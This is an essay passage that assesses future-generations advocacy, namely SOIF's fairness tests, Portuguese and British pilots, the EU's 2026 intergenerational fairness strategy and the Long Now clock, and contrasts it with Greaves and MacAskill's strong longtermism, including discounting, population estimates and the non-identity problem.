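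SOIF also decided against cost-benefit analysis, which converts all of a policy's effects into money. It did so partly because a human life or a wetland is hard to price, but mainly because it wanted assessors to concentrate on what directly matters to people and the planet. The choice is defensible and spares assessors some false precision, but it leaves them with no common unit for weighing a smaller pension in 2010 against a higher tax bill in 2030. They have to use their judgement, and the bank's team warned that the process is subjective enough to make peer review or several independent assessments crucial.

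When the trade-offs are closely balanced, the guide leaves the decision to political judgement. This is democratically proper, but it returns the hardest cases to the politicians whose short-termism was the reason for the test. Very different policies can also receive the same verdict. A later academic exercise applied the framework to the pension plans of two Portuguese parties, the free-market Iniciativa Liberal and the left-wing Bloco de Esquerda, and rated both as probably fair. The framework is more useful for helping officials notice effects they would have missed than for choosing between policies.

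### Has it changed any decision?

The other two Portuguese pilots stopped after the diagnostic stage without a verdict. Portugal's Court of Auditors examined emergency payments to workers laid off during the pandemic and found eight areas that needed more analysis. A government foresight team looked at a hydrogen production strategy, which promised long-term benefits but raised serious questions about social equity, maritime security and water supplies. Both teams said the exercise had broadened their thinking. But the layoff payments and the pension reform were already in force, so an assessment could have influenced only the hydrogen strategy before the government acted.

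In Britain, volunteers used the tool on bills going through Parliament, working with the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, the informal group of MPs and peers that had supported Lord Bird's bill. They assessed five pieces of legislation, including the controversial Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill, according to the School of International Futures' *Future Check*. Each check covers more than 40 areas of impact, and a second volunteer reviews it. The APPG for Future Generations warns that a check cannot make a final judgement on whether a policy is fair. This is a more modest approach than the one in Portugal, which gives verdicts on a five-point scale.

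MPs' feedback was warm, and one called the checks "absolutely fantastic", but this doesn't show that they had any influence. In its impact report for 2020–21, the APPG for Future Generations claimed credit for two policy changes but attributed neither to the checks. It said that a paper on risk management had led to a government promise to review how it assesses risks, and that its own work with the MP Philippa Whitford had led to the Scottish Government's plans for a future generations commissioner.

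SOIF hoped that by 2025 Portugal would fully implement the framework and other countries would adopt it. It reports that Portugal's president, Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa, promised in 2022 to champion fairness between generations. SOIF's accounts describe pilots, training courses and satisfied users, but they do not identify any policy that a government changed because of an assessment.

### From Lisbon to Brussels

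The European Union gave SOIF a larger audience. In 2024 Glenn Micallef became the first European commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, and in February 2025 he launched work on an EU strategy. In *The EU kicks off its journey towards intergenerational fairness*, SOIF says it played "a leading role" in shaping this agenda in Europe over the previous decade. The article also mentions several other organisations that were involved.

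The School of International Futures (SOIF) set out what it wanted in a March 2025 policy brief, *Advancing Long-Term Governance and Intergenerational Fairness in the European Union*. The European Commission responded to SOIF and others on 5 March 2026 with its *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*.

| What SOIF asked for | What the Commission adopted |
|---|---|
| A Committee for the Future in the European Parliament | No committee, though the strategy praises Finland's |
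| An ombudsman for future generations, or a wider role for the existing EU Ombudsman | Neither |
| Fairness assessments of EU proposals | Continued use of the "Youth Check" on major proposals, and support for an AI-enabled foresight tool |
| Treaty reform | No proposal |
| Better long-term data, with the EU's statistical office as a hub | An Intergenerational Fairness Index |
| Dialogues between generations | Support for dialogues, citizens' panels and participatory budgeting |
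| Action on the UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations | A progress report in early 2028, to inform the EU's contribution to the UN's follow-up |

The Commission accepted the requests for information and discussion but not those that would have created a new institution or changed the treaties. The Youth Check is also a poor substitute for SOIF's test, because it examines effects on young people who are already alive.

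Even where the two columns match, SOIF may not be the reason. The Commission does not mention SOIF in the strategy. It credits a public consultation that included a European Citizens' Panel, whose recommendations led to several of the same measures, including the index. SOIF was one of many groups and people asking for similar things.

The panel also made a more ambitious proposal for an independent Council for Intergenerational Fairness, with one chamber of scientific experts and another of citizens chosen by lot. The proposal resembles Krznaric's combination of guardians and assemblies, and it came from ordinary citizens whom the Commission had invited to deliberate. The Commission left it out. *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026), an analysis by the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, a campaign group that supports the council, calls the omission surprising.

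The strategy is a "communication", which sets a political direction but creates no legal obligations. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations points out that such documents often lead to legislation, and it considers this one a significant step forward. But it complains that the Commission paid little attention to public debt. It adds that member states control most of the policies that redistribute money between generations, such as pensions, taxes and housing, so the new index cannot measure how well the EU itself is doing.

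The Good Lobby (2026), another advocacy group, is harsher, objecting that the Commission relies on tools it already had, does not clearly define intergenerational fairness and gives nobody a way to enforce it. The missing definition matters most for SOIF's purposes, because officials can claim that almost any policy respects an undefined principle. SOIF's five questions have their faults, but they give officials something definite to disagree about.

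### The clock in the mountain

The Long Now Foundation works much further from government. Its founders in 1996 included the computer designer Danny Hillis, the musician Brian Eno and Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*. They wanted to make long-term thinking more common. The foundation's best-known project is a mechanical clock designed to run for 10,000 years.

Hillis first imagined a clock that would tick once a year and send out a cuckoo every thousand years. A prototype started running on the last day of 1999 and went to the Science Museum in London. In 2018 engineers began installing the full-size clock, which is about 150 metres tall, inside a mountain in west Texas. The land belongs to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who has put tens of millions of dollars into the project. The difference in temperature between day and night keeps the clock going, and visitors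 supply the energy to move the dials and ring the bells. The ten bells can ring in 3,628,800 different orders, enough for a new one every day for just under 10,000 years.

The foundation has also held regular public talks since 2003 and puts recordings online. Alexander Rose, its director for many years, studied organisations that have survived for centuries, partly to learn who might look after the 10,000-year clock. Many are small family firms, such as Japanese inns and sake breweries. This research could interest anyone designing a guardian of the future, given how quickly Israel and Hungary dismantled theirs. But it is hard to learn why organisations survive by studying only the survivors, since many inns that closed may have had the same habits. The foundation turned thirty in 2026, and in January of that year Brand published the first part of a book on maintenance.

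Brand's theory of "pace layers" explains how such projects might affect politics. He divides civilisation into six layers, from fastest-changing to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. New ideas are tried out in the fast layers, which the slow layers stabilise and constrain. Because culture changes more slowly than governance and constrains it, a society that came to consider the distant future as a matter of course would eventually expect its politicians to do the same. Brand hopes that the clock will change how people think about time, as photographs of the Earth from space changed how they thought about the environment.

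The comparison shows how hard the theory is to test. The famous photographs of the late 1960s came shortly before the first Earth Day in 1970, and environmental campaigners used them widely. But Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had already alarmed the public about pesticides in 1962, and Americans could see the smog, so nobody can say how much the pictures added. The clock has had less time and far fewer viewers, and no study appears to have examined whether it or the talks changed how anyone votes or governs. People who attend the talks probably cared about the future already. The theory also predicts that culture will change slowly, so its supporters can always respond to a lack of results by saying that more time is needed.

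The Long Now Foundation is not known to have called for a guardian or a citizens' assembly in its own name. It gives a platform to people who do, such as its research fellow Krznaric. It has also hosted Kim Stanley Robinson, whose novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) imagines an international body that defends the rights of people not yet born. This brings the writers' proposals to a sympathetic audience but does not commit the foundation to them, and its supporters may still oppose offices such as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales.

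## How the popular case differs from philosophical longtermism

Krznaric, SOIF and the Long Now Foundation all want people to look further ahead, but none has worked out how much the distant future should count against present needs. Longtermist philosophers have tried to. They hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and some think it is the most important one. William MacAskill made the case to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Reviewing the book, Plant (2023) lists its three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives better.

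Krznaric could accept all three. He is not known to have commented on philosophical longtermism, so any disagreement has to be inferred from his views on other subjects. In a 2020 interview, FUTURES Podcast's *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, he uses "long-termism" to mean long-term thinking in general and says it isn't good in itself, pointing out that Hitler wanted a thousand-year Reich.

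### Discounting and the head count

Popular advocates and philosophical longtermists both refuse to count people's welfare for less merely because it comes later. Economists commonly discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 3 per cent, a benefit that arrives in a century counts for about 5 per cent of the same benefit today. At the same rate, the lives of 6.75 trillion people a thousand years from now would together count for slightly less than one life today.

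Krznaric calls discounting "gross intergenerational injustice" and complains that it leads governments to disregard practically every benefit more than fifty years away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent this is an exaggeration, since a benefit fifty years away would still count for 23 per cent of its full value. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) describe the premise that lateness alone should not reduce a benefit's value as "near-essential" to their argument. They say that almost all moral philosophers accept this premise, while economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38 per cent accepted it.

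Other reasons to discount future benefits are that they may never arrive and that future people may be so rich that an extra pound means little to them. Longtermists can accept both reasons, but Krznaric attacks the second, arguing that no amount of money could reverse the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. This is a good argument about irreplaceable losses but a weak one about a bypass, which a richer generation could build for itself. The two sides therefore share a fairly narrow claim, that a death in a hundred years is as bad as a death tomorrow.

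Krznaric also appeals to the number of people yet to be born. In his essay for the Long Now Foundation, he cites an estimate by the writer Richard Fisher that about 100 billion people have lived and died in the past 50,000 years. If births continue at this century's rate of about 135 million a year, another 6.75 trillion people will be born in the next 50,000. Krznaric says this way of thinking is rooted in utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much wellbeing as possible. But he uses the number only to show how wrong it would be to ignore so many people, and does no calculations with it. He then turns to the Native American principle of considering the seventh generation, which looks ahead 150 or 200 years.

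### What longtermists do with the numbers

Greaves and MacAskill do multiply in their defense of "strong" longtermism, a claim about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or how a graduate chooses a career. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

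Greaves and MacAskill's far future begins about a hundred years from now, which is also Krznaric's minimum for long-term thinking, but extends much further. If humanity lasts a million years, like a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives in each century, there are 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) lives to come. If people settle the Milky Way, there could be 10³⁶. Even a 0.01 per cent chance of that would add 10³² lives to the expected total, so the largest scenarios dominate the average. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and test their argument on two lower ones.

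Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of present actions often fade, but think there are exceptions, which they call "persistent states". These are conditions that last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve twice. Rule by a superintelligent AI, or by a dictator who uses one to make a regime permanent, might be another. If people today can make such a state slightly less likely, the benefit does not fade.

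To see whether this outweighs helping people now, they use anti-malarial bednets as a benchmark. Nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table gives their estimates of what $100 would achieve if spent in other ways, in lives saved or the equivalent. The last column applies the same estimates to Krznaric's count, which covers only the next 50,000 years.

| $100 spent on | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | Krznaric's 6.75 trillion |
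|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 0.000002 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 7 |
| Bednets (lives saved soon) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the two right-hand columns, only AI safety does better than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI safety row. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would remove one hundredth of that risk. They consider this cautious, since the median estimate in a survey of leading AI researchers was 5 per cent. But the survey did not cover how much risk $1 billion would remove. For anyone who doubts that humanity will settle space or create conscious machines, most of the case for strong longtermism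 rests on this guess.

### A worked example: one chance in a million

Suppose a government programme reduces the risk of imminent human extinction by one in a million. Using Krznaric's count of 6.75 trillion future births, the programme is worth one millionth of that total, or 6.75 million expected births. This assumes that if humanity avoids imminent extinction, it will last the full 50,000 years at a steady birth rate. The programme will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of making all 6.75 trillion births possible.

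SOIF's assessors would not reach this figure, because none of the five tests involves multiplying a probability by a number of births. They would notice that extinction restricts the choices of future generations and moves Portugal away from its vision for the future, but they could give the same answers whether the danger threatened trillions of births or a few thousand. The test about inherited inequality would not help either, because extinction leaves no rich and poor descendants to compare.

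The programme might even fail one of the tests, if it were expensive enough to put today's taxpayers at a disadvantage. SOIF designed the tests to find out who bears a burden, and the longtermist calculation leaves that out. The programme is worth 6.75 million expected births whether the government funds it by taxing yachts or by closing village schools. A longtermist can subtract the harm to the village children, but it will always look small beside millions of births.

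The example also shows that counting future people can support two different conclusions. Krznaric concludes that if these people are going to live, nobody should poison their rivers. Greaves and MacAskill, in their main calculation, also treat it as a loss if the people never live at all. Krznaric wants humanity to survive and worries about engineered pandemics, but he does not measure how bad extinction would be by counting the births it would prevent.

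### Whom does a bad policy wrong?

The non-identity problem, which arises because large policies change who is born, also bears on MacAskill's third premise, that we can make future people's lives go better. In Plant's example, a policy causes Bob to exist instead of Angela. Bob may have a happier life than Angela would have had, but the policy hasn't improved anyone's life, so Plant says the premise seems false.

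MacAskill's answer is the "total view", under which the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it. One outcome can therefore be better than another without being better or worse for anyone. For example, a world with Bob is better than a world with Angela because it contains more happiness.

Arguments from justice have more difficulty, because an injustice normally has a victim. Krznaric's charge that present generations are colonising the future therefore requires someone who is wronged. González-Ricoy replies by assigning rights to whoever turns out to be alive, which deals with the worst cases, such as a policy that leaves someone without safe water.

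The reply is weaker when everyone's rights are secure. If two energy policies would both leave the people of 2150 safe and comfortable, but one would make them much happier, rights to a livable climate give no reason to prefer that one. Rights also cannot explain why it would be bad if people peacefully stopped having children and humanity died out, since nobody would be left with a right to complain. The total view explains both cases easily.

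The total view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Philosophers call this the "repugnant conclusion", and Plant reports that many of them reject the total view outright. Some think, roughly, that making people happy is good, but creating more happy people is morally neutral. Greaves and MacAskill reply that their argument about AI survives this objection, because the population would be vast either way and only how well its members live would differ.

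The non-identity problem troubles longtermists later, when they move from what would be best to what people ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral prohibition applies. They answer the objection that nobody in particular would benefit by pointing to climate change. Most of its expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and climate policy affects who those people will be, but governments plainly ought to act. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen disputes the principle that high stakes override other moral considerations, and argues that the non-identity problem gives plausible grounds for denying that the duty follows. The climate example is still persuasive, but it supports Krznaric just as well, because if governments owe something to people whose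 identities depend on climate policy, they could owe it as a matter of justice.

### One planet, growth and inherited wrongs

Krznaric thinks humanity needs a single goal, "one-planet thriving", which means taking no more from the Earth than it can regenerate and producing no more waste than it can absorb. He cites an estimate that people currently use about 1.6 Earths a year. Once they have learned to live within this planet's limits, he says, they can terraform Mars as much as they like. He worries that dreams of escape make people less careful with the Earth, but gives no evidence that they do.

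The possibility of settling other planets accounts for much of Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, though they do not call for a space programme either. They therefore have a strong reason to keep that possibility open, while Krznaric has little reason to regret losing it. In the near term, a government could satisfy both sides by protecting the climate and preparing for pandemics.

Economic growth is harder to agree on, because Krznaric wants economies to stop depending on it, while MacAskill includes technological stagnation among the dangers to humanity's future. They could also disagree about geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to counter warming. Krznaric says an experiment might stop the Asian monsoon, and that people today have no right to impose such a risk on later generations. Someone who maximised expected value would compare that danger with the damage from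 unchecked warming, and might go ahead. Krznaric's principle is attractive, but it does not settle the matter, since failing to cool the planet also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* attacks MacAskill from an environmental position close to Krznaric's. It accuses him of reducing people and nature to calculations about value, in pursuit of the greatest possible number of humans or "posthumans". The criticism about calculation has some force, but the one about numbers is overstated, since much of the longtermist case concerns how well future people live. Krznaric shares some of the paper's concerns but is not known to have made either accusation.

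Krznaric and MacAskill draw different lessons from slavery. Krznaric sees it as a wrong that "bad ancestors" passed on through the racism in today's criminal justice systems, so he counts Black Lives Matter as a movement for the future. MacAskill uses abolition mainly as evidence that a few determined people can change the course of history. Plant doubts this, since other campaigns for rights suggest that many people often have the same idea at about the same time. Even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, that would be a magnificent achievement, but 300 years is short compared with a million. In a calculation of expected value, an old injustice matters only through its effects from now on. Krznaric's approach leaves room for the view that redress is owed even if providing it isn't the most efficient way to do good.

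The two sides also want different things from their readers. Krznaric tries to build a broad movement. He talks to investors about their legacies, asks MPs to think 30 or 50 years ahead, and would like to bring together school strikers, artists and transhumanists. The hostile essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism* recounts how longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar. Greaves and MacAskill accordingly consider whether a graduate should train as an AI safety researcher or a development economist, and favour AI safety.

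### Similar proposals for different reasons

In spite of all this, John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose several institutions that Krznaric's readers would recognise.

| Institution | Krznaric or SOIF | John and MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Chosen by lot from age 12 upwards, with some powers of enforcement | 50 to 250 well-paid members serving about two years, who only advise |
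| Check on new policies | SOIF's five tests | "Posterity impact statements", with no discount for lateness and no end date |
| Second chamber | A citizens' "House of the Future" in place of the House of Lords | An upper house, probably chosen by lot, that must approve every law |
| Legal rights | Rights for future generations | A constitution that protects present and future people |

John and MacAskill also want independent research institutes inside government. Their American example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies between 1972 and 1995, before Congress abolished it. One analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save around $60 billion.

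Their oddest idea is to set upper-house members' pensions decades later, based on how well their decisions have turned out. A later house might judge those decisions, knowing that its successors would judge it in turn. This gives members a reason to care about the next few decades, but not about the year 3000, because their pensions will have ended long before then.

Krznaric is bolder in the short run than the philosophical longtermists. Because of what happened to the guardians in Hungary and Israel, John and MacAskill recommend starting with bodies that have little formal power, and treat the upper house as a project for the coming decades or centuries. Greaves and MacAskill add a public investment fund that would pay out whenever a good opportunity to help the far future appeared. They consider a 2 per cent yearly risk of failure pessimistic, and cite a Texan school fund that has lasted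 since 1854. The four guardians in Finland, Israel, Hungary and Wales have served for about 52 years in total, and two of them lost their posts or most of their powers, which is a higher failure rate of close to 4 per cent a year. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but a fund with a 4 per cent yearly risk of failure would have about a one in sixty chance of lasting a century.

Public institutions suit longtermists for another reason. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) argues that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Greaves and MacAskill's figures suggest one possible reason. If $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers it by one in ten billion, which is hard to take seriously. An institution that spends the full $1 billion lowers it by one in 100,000,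 which is much larger than the risks that persuade people to wear seat belts.

The popular and longtermist proposals are more alike in the institutions they call for than in what those institutions would work on. A posterity impact statement on the motorway near Newport might list few effects beyond the first century, because the effects of a road probably fade. Howe's objections about borrowing and transport would still matter to the people who live there. A longtermist commissioner might leave the road to others and spend the seven-year term on reducing the risk from engineered viruses.

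### What each side can teach the other

Longtermists can fairly object that Krznaric cites 6.75 trillion future people but makes very little use of the figure. If numbers matter, he needs to explain why preventing extinction should not come well ahead of most of his other causes. He could answer that numbers matter only among people who will exist, and that nobody has a duty to create more people. Many philosophers hold something like this view. But a government with limited money still could not use it to decide whether to restore a forest, reform the courts or stockpile vaccines, and Krznaric offers no method for choosing.

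Longtermists do have a method, but it relies on very uncertain estimates. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it would almost certainly save no one and leave the thousand to die. Greaves and MacAskill admit that such "fanaticism" is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They also imagine that longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity by force.

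Krznaric's version of the golden rule is that we should treat future generations as we would want past ones to have treated us. This is more modest than philosophical longtermism and in some ways safer. People today might reasonably wish that their ancestors had left more forests standing, but few wish that medieval peasants had gone hungry to make the twenty-first century slightly more likely. The rule is less useful for new dangers. Medieval people could not have wiped out humanity, so nobody knows from experience how much sacrifice it would be fair to ask of people who could.
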